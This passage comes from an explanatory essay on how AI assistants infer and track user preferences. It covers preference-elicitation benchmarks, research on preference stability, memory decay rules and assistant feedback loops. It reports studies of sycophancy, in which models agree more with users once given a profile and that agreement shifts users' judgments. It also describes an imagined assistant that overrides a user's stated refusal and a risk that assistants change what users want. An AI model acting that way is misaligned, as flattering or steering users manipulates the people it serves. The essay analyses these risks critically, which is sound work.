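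A question about the same feature can be easy for one person to answer and hard for another. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, nobody could answer questions about all ten features straight away. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. These results don't show that participants had found lasting preferences, because the researchers counted any preference a participant wrote down, and people can write down a preference they didn't hold before and won't keep.

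Saracay's team then built CoShop, a test in which an assistant talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the item that a real customer had bought or rated highly.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
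| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The models tested are all older than the best ones of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, so searching wasn't the main difficulty. The models asked many questions but typically gave no technical explanations. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm things they had already said. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones was enough to raise its average score from 36% to 46%.

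CoShop is a good test of whether an assistant gives people what they need to form a view. But each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and the "right" preference for every feature is whatever that item has. Once the shopper forms a preference, it never changes, so the assistant can fail to bring out a preference but can't create a wrong one. Although CoShop describes preferences as constructed, the test is closer to Plott's view that people already have preferences and need help discovering them. An assistant that talked real customers into caring about lug depth could do well on a similar test without serving them any better.

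Most people comparing job offers can say what salary they want. Someone who has never had a 38-hour week may need to picture an ordinary day in each job before they can say how much the extra time matters, and a pension scheme may mean nothing to them until the assistant explains it. The assistant chooses which day to describe and which advantages of the pension to mention, and both choices can affect how much weight the user ends up giving to free time and the pension.

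### Why inference has the same problem

An assistant can't avoid this problem by inferring preferences instead of asking. The user who turned down five hours of overtime at $30 an hour was also answering a yes-or-no question, at a price the employer had set. If the prominence effect applies, the user gave more weight to whatever they consider most important than they would have when answering a matching question. The refusal is still evidence, but of how the user decides when someone makes them an offer.

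When an assistant proposes the options, it may set the weight it then infers from the user's choice. Suppose it drafts a message to an employer that says "I could work up to 45 hours a week," and the user sends it unchanged. The assistant could conclude that 45 hours suits the user, even though it chose the number. Defaults affect what people choose. Ioannidis and colleagues' review includes experiments with more than 19,000 people who could pay whatever they wanted. Those who saw a higher suggested amount paid about 13% more on average.

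Even a shift that small can matter when a decision is close. Suppose the user would accept any value from $20 to $40 for a free hour. An assistant that mentions $50 as an example might get an answer of $35, and one that mentions $10 might get $22. The offers break even at $26, so the assistant would tell the user that B is better in the first case and that A is better in the second. In either case, the user could then answer ten more questions consistently, and the assistant would grow more confident in a rate that began with its own example.

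Asking in more than one format can show whether the format is shaping the answer. If the user picks B at $75,000 and also says that B at $68,000 would be as good as A, the answers agree, and the assistant has better grounds for its recommendation. Agreement is weaker evidence if both answers came in the same conversation, since the user may have used one to work out the other. A developer can learn more by randomly varying the format or example across many users and measuring how much the answers change. This shows the average effect of a question, but not what any one user would have said without it.

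### Architects and archaeologists

A questioner who can't avoid shaping the answer can at least shape it carefully. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this in 1993, in a critique of surveys that ask people how much they would pay for cleaner water or protected wetlands. Few people already have such a figure in mind. The three researchers argued that survey designers should work as architects, who help people build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. They recommended that people weigh each consideration explicitly, as in the additive model.

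For the user with two offers, the assistant could point out that their matching answer puts the value of an hour at $17 while their choice puts it at $26 or more, and ask what they make of the difference. They might decide they picked B because it sounded like what a good parent would do, or that $80,000 was a careless guess. Either way, they would settle on a rate knowing what it implied, and could give reasons for it.

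If a preference is built during questioning, nobody can check it against an original. Slovic accepts this, and places the truth more in the process of building a preference than in the outcome. The process then has to be transparent and free of arbitrary steps, which is hard for an assistant that must ask some question first. Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who applied the idea to doctors. If a patient forms a preference while a doctor lays out the options, the doctor is helping to make that preference, even if the patient makes the decision. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but admitted that he had no simple rules for how. Whether an assistant wrongs a user by shaping a preference depends partly on how it does so, which the section on manipulation discusses.

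The architect's approach would also be a mistake when the user already has a preference. The students who couldn't price a bottle of wine knew which of two bottles they would rather have. A user who keeps the Sabbath doesn't need help forming a view on Saturday shifts, and may resent an assistant that treats their view as unfinished. Many people do have to work out how much pay they would trade for free time, and the assistant can keep a record of how they did it. "Chose B at $75,000 when shown both offers, but said $80,000 would make them equal" is more useful in a later conversation than "values free time at $26 an hour", because it shows that the user hadn't settled the matter.

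## How preferences change over time and with context

A user who picked offer A in March may pick offer B, which has shorter hours, in October. If the assistant stored the earlier answer, it now has two conflicting records, and what it should do depends on why the choices differ. Five explanations for the difference can look the same in a chat log.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence that would point to it |
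|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The two offers are almost equally good for the user | They go back and forth when the assistant asks again |
| Different contexts | The user had a debt in March, or a bad week at work in October | The old answer returns when the old circumstances do |
| New facts | The user has learned what evening childcare costs | They mention the cost, and would switch back if the figure proved wrong |
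| Real change in values | A new child has made time at home matter more to them | The new preference lasts for months and shows up in other decisions, such as refusing work trips |
| Induced preference change | The assistant kept describing B as the choice of a devoted parent | Similar users whose assistant gave neutral descriptions don't change in the same way |

One event can fit several rows. A new child adds childcare costs, makes free time especially valuable for a few exhausting months, and may also change what the user wants from life. Only the last of these is a change in values. Debt can lead someone to accept overtime they would once have refused, even though they care about free time as much as before. Their old tradeoff should return once they have paid off the debt.

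Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. A bad week mostly affects short-term wants, so an assistant that records "wants to quit" on a Friday evening as one of the user's values has put a passing want in the wrong layer.

The explanations also call for different responses. An assistant should average over random variation, store a contextual preference together with its context, and update its advice when the facts change. If the user's values have changed, it should stop relying on the old ones. Change induced by the assistant itself is the hardest to detect, because one person's chat log doesn't show what they would have wanted with a different assistant. An assistant can cause such change just by agreeing with the user, and training on user approval can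 reward that agreement.

### The same question ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how much people's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. They asked participants the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two patients who needed a kidney, and participants chose who should get the only one available. In the larger of the two studies, the patients could differ in years of life gained, time on the waiting list, elderly dependents, weight and the hours they could work afterwards. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared in every session in a shuffled layout.

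Participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three repeated pairs with an obvious answer, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided opinion. (The 10% to 18% range mentioned earlier covers both studies.) Only five of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answers throughout.

The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two scores, the more often that person changed their answer. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one of the divisive pairs, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Slips are also unlikely, since participants could go back after each choice and did so less than 2% of the time.

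The logistic choice model predicts this pattern. With the sensitivity used earlier for the job offers, a user who values a free hour at $28 picks B 58% of the time and A 42%, even if their values stay the same. At $40 an hour, they pick A only 8% of the time. A switch from B to A is therefore weak evidence that their values have changed if the assistant's estimate was near the break-even rate of $26, and much stronger evidence if the estimate was far above it. This is a problem for an assistant that chooses questions by expected information gain, because the most informative questions are often close calls, where answers are least stable.

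The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. This method understates people's consistency, because even models of an imaginary person who always followed the same rules agreed on only 89%. The study was also small. Its participants made hypothetical decisions about strangers, so a user choosing a job may be more consistent.

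### How much values change over years

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied basic values using 18 years of data on German peace activists and 26 years of data on a representative German sample. They found that people's values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life.

According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies of how adults' values change either compare people of different ages at one time or follow the same people for three years at most. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that older people tend to care more about values such as tradition and security, but they also grew up in different times, so age may not be the cause. The same paper lists Schwartz's possible sources of value change in adults, including wars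 and economic crises, physical decline, and life events such as marrying, having a child or retiring.

Preferences that change slowly on average can still change suddenly for one person. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to look for sudden changes. At each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the plans that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

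Some of that movement is probably random variation. The figure rises to 46% if moves of two points count, and to 70% if moves of one point count. Events that participants cancelled would make a useful comparison, because an event that never happened can't have changed anyone's ratings. Li and colleagues left those events out of their estimate, so the share of movement caused by events that did take place remains unknown. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

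### Whether people see change coming

An assistant could ask users how long they expect a preference to last, but their forecasts may be poor. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked some people to predict how they would answer questions about themselves in ten years, and others to recall how they would have answered ten years earlier. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This held for personality, the importance of ten basic values, and preferences such as favourite food.

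In another of their experiments, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week.

Critics raised two objections. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the researchers hadn't followed the same people over time to compare their predictions with what happened. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a statistical problem, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains. The post's example is about extraversion, but the same reasoning applies to free time. Someone who rates its importance at 50 out of 100 may expect that rating to move 15 points in ten years without knowing in which direction. Their best single prediction is still 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so the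 study would count them as expecting no change. According to the post, when readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data where possible, the effect largely disappeared.

Questions about whether a preference will be the same or different have a similar flaw. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance of having a new best friend in ten years should still answer "the same", because that is more likely. But this objection doesn't apply when Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change. People again expected less change than they remembered.

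*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and another 203 for four months around graduation. Students' ratings of their personality and values generally changed more than they had predicted. Random variation explains part of this, because two noisy answers will differ even if the person hasn't changed. Students also predicted more improvement than occurred on average, mostly because few of them expected to get worse at anything. Random variation is a less likely explanation for that result.

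Researchers still dispute the size of the bias. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) found that 36% of people expected too little change over nine years, 38% were right and 26% expected too much. Yet the average person's rating moved by 0.97 points on an 11-point scale, more than the predicted 0.82. The dispute is therefore less about the data than about whether a bias found in roughly a third of people should be called a general illusion. Life satisfaction isn't a preference, so these figures may not apply to value tradeoffs.

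When a user says "I'll never want a job with long hours," that is good evidence of what they want now and weaker evidence of what they'll want in five years. But the assistant shouldn't assume that the user will change their mind, since many people don't.

### Coming to like what one chose

Making a choice can change a preference. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that people come to value what they chose, and ran many similar experiments over the next half-century.

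In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are noisy, and a choice reveals something about a person's preferences that their first rating missed. Suppose a user's real liking for offer B is 60 out of 100 and for offer A is 50, but they rate both at 55 while distracted. When they choose, they will probably pick B, because they do like it more. If their next ratings are accurate, B, the chosen offer, rises from 55 to 60 and A, the rejected one, falls from 55 to 50, even though the user's liking for each has stayed the same.

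Chen and Risen's solution was a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. If this group's second ratings show a wider gap between the options they later choose and those they reject, the choice can't be the cause, because it hasn't happened yet. Only the extra widening in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second is evidence of a changed preference. Chen and Risen found that the gap did widen in the control group, so the classic design had been mixing this widening with any effect of the choice itself.

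Later experiments that avoid the problem still find that choosing changes preferences. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people make "blind" choices between holiday destinations. Participants believed the names were flashing up too quickly to read, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols, so their choices couldn't reflect any existing preference. Afterwards, they raised their ratings of destinations they thought they had chosen, but not of those a computer had chosen for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman, which covered only designs that address Chen and Risen's objection, also found a real but fairly modest effect.

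Kanwal and Tran report that choices change preferences most often when the preferences were already weak or uncertain, as they are for many people comparing two job offers. A user who hesitates for weeks and then takes the job with more free time may value free time more a month later, partly because they took that job. They might have come to value money more if they had taken the higher-paying one. If the assistant's recommendation decided the choice, the shift counts as induced preference change.

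### How fast to forget

Because preferences can change, old evidence should usually count for less than new evidence. A simple rule halves the weight of each piece of evidence after a fixed period, called the half-life:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

Suppose a user declined overtime at $30 an hour four times a year ago and has accepted it twice this month. The assistant again starts by giving equal probability to a free hour being worth $15 or $40. In the logistic model used earlier for overtime, each refusal multiplies the odds of $40 by 4, and each acceptance divides them by about 3.04. To apply the decay rule, the assistant raises each factor to the power of its weight. With a half-life of six months, a year-old refusal has a weight of 0.25:

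odds of $40 = 4^(4 × 0.25) / 3.04² ≈ 0.43

This is a probability of 30%. Other half-lives give very different results.

| Half-life | Weight of a year-old refusal | Probability that an hour is worth $40 | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 1 | 97% | B |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 63% | B |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 30% | A |
| 1 month | 0.0002 | 10% | A |

The right answer depends on why the user accepted the overtime. If they needed money for a car repair, an assistant that forgets quickly would recommend a year of long hours because of one expensive month. If their values have changed for good, an assistant that never forgets would adjust slowly, needing five acceptances to bring the probability back to about 50%.

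Fast forgetting also limits how well an assistant can know someone. If the user provides one piece of evidence a month and the half-life is one month, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2. Even after ten years, the assistant would have the equivalent of two observations and would easily mistake random variation for change. With a half-life of six months, the limit is about nine observations.

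Preferences last for different lengths of time, so no single rate of discounting old answers suits all of them. A user's refusal to work on the Sabbath may last a lifetime, while a wish to quit a job after a bad week may pass within days. An answer's age is also a crude guide to whether it still applies. The birth of a child can make last month's answer out of date, and a new debt can make a two-year-old answer relevant again.

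An assistant can respond to such events only if it has kept the old answer and the reason for it. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI memory systems store only the latest state, so an update can erase information that still applies in some circumstances. The paper's alternative, EvoMem, keeps a history of updates alongside the current memory. Each entry records the memory before and after an update, the reason for the update and the evidence behind it. For the user with two offers, an entry might read, "Preferred A while paying off a debt. Now prefers B because the debt is cleared." If the user borrows again, the assistant can find the earlier preference.

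The benefit has been small so far. EvoMem raised accuracy by an average of 1.5% on tests covering software, computer tasks and user preferences. The AI agents in the study averaged 39.6% on these tests.

### Tests of context and change

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell which context a preference belongs to. It contains 756 conversation histories for simulated users whose preferences depend on a person, place, tool or activity. One user, a researcher, wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and to use computational ones when working with Dr. Park. A model reads eight earlier conversations and must infer which preference applies to a new request.

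The histories come in three types. In consistent histories, the user has held the relevant preference in the same context before. Contrasting histories add an opposite preference from another context. Changing histories include an opposite preference the user once held in the same context. The F1 score combines how much of the real preference the model found with how much of its answer was correct.

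| Model | Consistent | Contrasting | Changing | All histories | Given only the relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 66.5 |

These models date from early 2025 or before. All of them did much better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right context was a large part of the difficulty. Surprisingly, most of the ten models in the study scored highest on histories in which a preference changed. Kim and colleagues traced this to a tendency to favour recent conversations, where the current preference usually appears. This tendency doesn't help when two current preferences apply in different contexts. An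 assistant that relied only on the latest conversation could give the researcher advice suited to Dr. Park for a paper with Dr. Chen.

*HorizonBench* is a harder test of change over time. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. The users mention life events without saying how their preferences changed as a result. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. When a preference has changed, one of the five answer options fits the old preference.

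The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, where random guessing would get 20%. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. When models chose a wrong answer to a question about a changed preference, they chose the outdated one 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. Relying on old preferences is therefore a consistent error, but it accounts for only a small part of the low scores. (The scores are also low by design, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.)

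Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower on changed preferences when it saw only the ten most recent turns (42.8%) than when it saw the full history (52.1%).

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively, when those conversations also included one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. The models often failed to infer the preference from the evidence they were given.

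People can often infer a user's new preference from what the user says about a life event. In a check of 60 questions, the majority of three human judges picked the intended new preference 87% of the time, after reading the old preference and what the user had said about the event. But the judges knew that something might have changed and had a list of options. In the survey of 160 people, fewer than a fifth of events came with a large shift in several preferences, so an assistant that assumed such a shift after every life event would usually be wrong. When a user mentions a new baby, the assistant has good reason to doubt its old note about working hours but not enough evidence to write a new one, so it can ask, "Has the baby changed how you feel about the longer hours?"

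## How an assistant can reinforce its own guesses

An assistant that keeps using an old note about a user instead of asking can create a feedback loop. The note shapes the assistant's answers, and the assistant then treats the user's reactions to those answers as evidence that the note is right. It can become much more confident while learning very little about the user.

### Three acceptances

After the user declined five hours of overtime at $30 an hour, the assistant put an 80% probability on a free hour being worth $40 to them and 20% on it being worth $15. Suppose it stores the note "prefers free time to extra pay". Over the next few weeks the user asks how to answer a client who wants a Saturday call, whether to apply for a promotion, and how to plan a busy week. The assistant fits each answer to the note. It drafts a polite refusal to the client, lists the promotion's longer hours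 before its higher pay, and keeps Friday afternoon free. Each time the user replies, "Thanks, that works."

These replies are some evidence for the note, but not much, because people often accept a reasonable suggestion that doesn't quite suit them. Suppose users accept a tailored answer 90% of the time if the guess behind it is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The odds start at 4 to 1, so after three acceptances they are:

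4 × (0.9 / 0.7)³ ≈ 8.5

This is a probability of about 90%. But the assistant may treat each acceptance like the user's original refusal of overtime, which the assistant had not suggested. That refusal was four times as likely if an hour was worth $40, so the assistant multiplies the odds by four each time and reaches 256 to 1.

| Acceptances | Justified probability | Probability if the assistant counts each as an unprompted choice |
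|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 83.7% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 99.6% |

Suppose the assistant makes the same guess about 100 users. It is right about 80, of whom 58 accept all three answers, and wrong about 20, of whom 7 accept all three. So it is wrong about 7 of the 65 users who accepted everything. If its 99.6% confidence were justified, it would be wrong about fewer than one.

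A rejection would teach the assistant more than an acceptance. Users reject a tailored answer 10% of the time if the guess behind it is right and 30% if it is wrong, so one rejection divides the odds that the guess is right by three. That lowers the probability from 80% to 57%, and the assistant would need more than four acceptances to bring it back up. But if the probability has already reached 99.6%, one rejection only lowers it to 98.8%.

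Even a probability of 90% is too high if the acceptances aren't independent. Some people go along with nearly every suggestion. In the extreme case, each user accepts either everything or nothing, and the acceptance rates of 90% and 70% are the shares of users who accept everything. The first acceptance then shows which type the user is, so the next two add no information and the probability stays at 84%.

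The loop can also change the user. A user who values a free hour at $15 but follows advice meant for someone who values it at $40 will skip the promotion and get used to free Fridays. Since people tend to value what they have chosen, the user may come to care more about free time. The assistant's wrong guess may then become right, and its records would look the same as if the guess had been right from the start.

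### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have observed the complete loop in people, from an assistant's first guess about a user's value tradeoff to a change in that tradeoff. Researchers have tested parts of the loop separately, with different kinds of evidence for each part.

| Part of the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models agree more when they have a profile of the user | Tests of AI models, some using real people's conversations |
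| Agreement changes people's judgment, and they rate it highly | Experiments with people |
| Choices can fail to show what a user really wants | Mathematical proof |
| Repeated rounds end in a fixed belief or preference | Mathematical models and simulations |
| Users' messages become less varied after model updates | Observation of real users, with other possible causes |

### From a profile to a more agreeable answer

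In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five AI models ten requests for personal advice, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

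Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile that summarized the student based on those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without information | Change with past conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
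| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The GPT 5.1 result shows that a model can have information about a user without becoming more agreeable. For the other models, the information may not explain the whole increase. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the student's history. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic. Models that had inferred a student's personality more accurately didn't agree with that student significantly more.

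The researchers also tested whether models repeat a user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained government policies on political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students then rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics. On average, the conversations made no significant difference. But the match was a quarter to half a point closer when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

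This is partly reassuring, since a model that can't work out a user's views can't echo them. But it doesn't show that wrong guesses are harmless. If a model mistook a conservative student for a liberal and slanted its explanation accordingly, the student would have rated it a poor match, so the slant wouldn't have shown up as mirroring. Jain and colleagues also didn't test whether the answers changed what students believed.

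An assistant should usually take a user's word that free time matters more to them than money, but it should object if they say offer B is safe because small firms never lay anyone off. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, builds this distinction into how it scores agreement. The researchers first label the claim in a user's message, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of values. An AI grader then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts against the model only if the claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

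The team tested 14 models on SycoDrift, a collection of 3,298 messages it wrote for synthetic users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect.

The effect was weaker when a conversation of 32,000 tokens separated the profile from the message, with an increase of only 2.4 to 3.5 points. Without any profile, a long conversation involving a synthetic user raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, while one about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5. A short profile that an assistant loads just before each new question therefore probably has more influence than the same facts far back in an old chat.

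In both studies, some effects appeared only when the information about the user was right. So the loop may be more dangerous when a mostly accurate profile contains one error than when the profile is completely wrong. For example, an assistant might wrongly infer from a user's dislike of their manager that they love free time. The accurate parts of the profile would make the answers sound right, and the user would have less reason to question the rest. Neither study tested a profile like that.

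Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for the common explanation that models agree readily because people reward agreement when they compare answers for training. They examined three datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, which contains crowdworkers' comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers people in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most on mistaken claims about morality or relationships, where the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

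Developers can also push a model towards agreement when they use an AI to grade its answers during training. Claude Opus wrote the researchers' grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and these rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. With 20 values picked at random, emphasizing the value sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it.

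### From an agreeable answer to a changed judgment

The best evidence from people concerns what happens after a model agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

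| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect of agreement on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew more about them than any reply could contain. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, in which 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

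People also preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment. An assistant that treats trust and good ratings as signs that it has understood the user could therefore conclude that it has done so when it has only flattered them.

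These experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live chats, one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper). Some of the difference between the two models' effects may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as support.

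The experiments also measured judgments right after a single conversation, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up. And believing you were right to skip a friend's wedding is different from valuing a free hour at $40. Flattery may sway people's views of their own conduct more easily than their sense of what they would give up for an evening at home, though preferences about unfamiliar tradeoffs are easy to shift too.

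### From acceptance to evidence

The last step depends on how an assistant interprets acceptance. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes an imagined user who tells an assistant late at night that they are too tired to write a report for their manager. The assistant has inferred from earlier chats that the user is afraid of losing their job. It keeps suggesting easier ways to finish, and finally points out that the user is still there, arguing with it. The user gives in, feels rather proud of the report, and trusts the assistant more.

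Yao argues that each of an assistant's replies contains inferences about the user, which stay in the conversation and shape the assistant's next inference. Over time the assistant gives less weight to the user's latest message, so that it treats even "I don't want to do it" as a request for a better plan. Yao presents this as a conceptual framework and has no data on how often it happens.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that choices can be uninformative even when the assistant has done nothing to influence them. Their mathematical user chooses repeatedly among several options and learns which ones go well. The assistant sees the choices but not how they turned out. Some users have a fixed bias in how they perceive results. If an option really goes well with probability μ, the user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure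 as a success with probability v. To this user, the option seems to go well with probability:

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

Suppose 40% of a user's evening shifts go well, and the user judges those correctly but also thinks half of the bad ones were fine. Evening shifts then seem to the user to go well 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. This user will accept them exactly as often as an unbiased user for whom 70% really do go well, so the assistant can't tell the two apart from their choices, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about behaviour in general, and here one simple, common bias is enough to cause the problem.

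Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which a user who expects an option to go well tends to overlook the times it goes badly. Such a user may settle on a worse option and never leave it. An experimenter could expose the bias by making the option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased user would give up on it. But an assistant can't reasonably do this to a user, for example by making their evenings go badly to find out whether they like working then. Whether it could detect the bias just by watching remains an open question.

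Once an assistant starts giving advice, that advice also influences the user's choices. A user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026). Repeated choices may therefore come from an existing preference, from earlier exposure, or from both. According to the same paper, these feedback loops don't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken them. For example, a user whose assistant keeps their Fridays free might reconsider after checking their bank balance, talking to their partner or seeing colleagues get promoted.

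Ordinary measures of success may not reveal the problem. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, argues that a system caught in such a loop looks successful by its own criteria, because it predicts the user well and grows more confident. In the overtime example, 86% of users accept a tailored answer at first, counting both the 80 users whose preferences the assistant has guessed correctly and the 20 whose preferences it hasn't. If those 20 gradually come to want what the assistant assumed they wanted, acceptance rises to 90%. A developer would see this as better personalization, although the increase came only from the assistant changing what those 20 people want.

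*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) presents a personalization method and warns that a model may treat past feedback as a signal to agree with the user's beliefs, and that repeated interactions may then reinforce those beliefs. It describes this risk as more serious for opinions and values than for style.

To test the complete loop, researchers could give some volunteers' assistants a deliberately wrong note about how much the volunteer values free time, and give other volunteers' assistants no note. They would measure each volunteer's tradeoff before and after several months of use, with questions the assistant never saw. If the first group's tradeoffs moved towards the note, the assistant would have changed them. If only the assistant's confidence changed, the loop would have misled the assistant without changing the user. The volunteers would need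 to agree beforehand to an experiment that might alter what they want, which is probably one reason nobody has reported running it.

### When the user and the assistant pull in different directions

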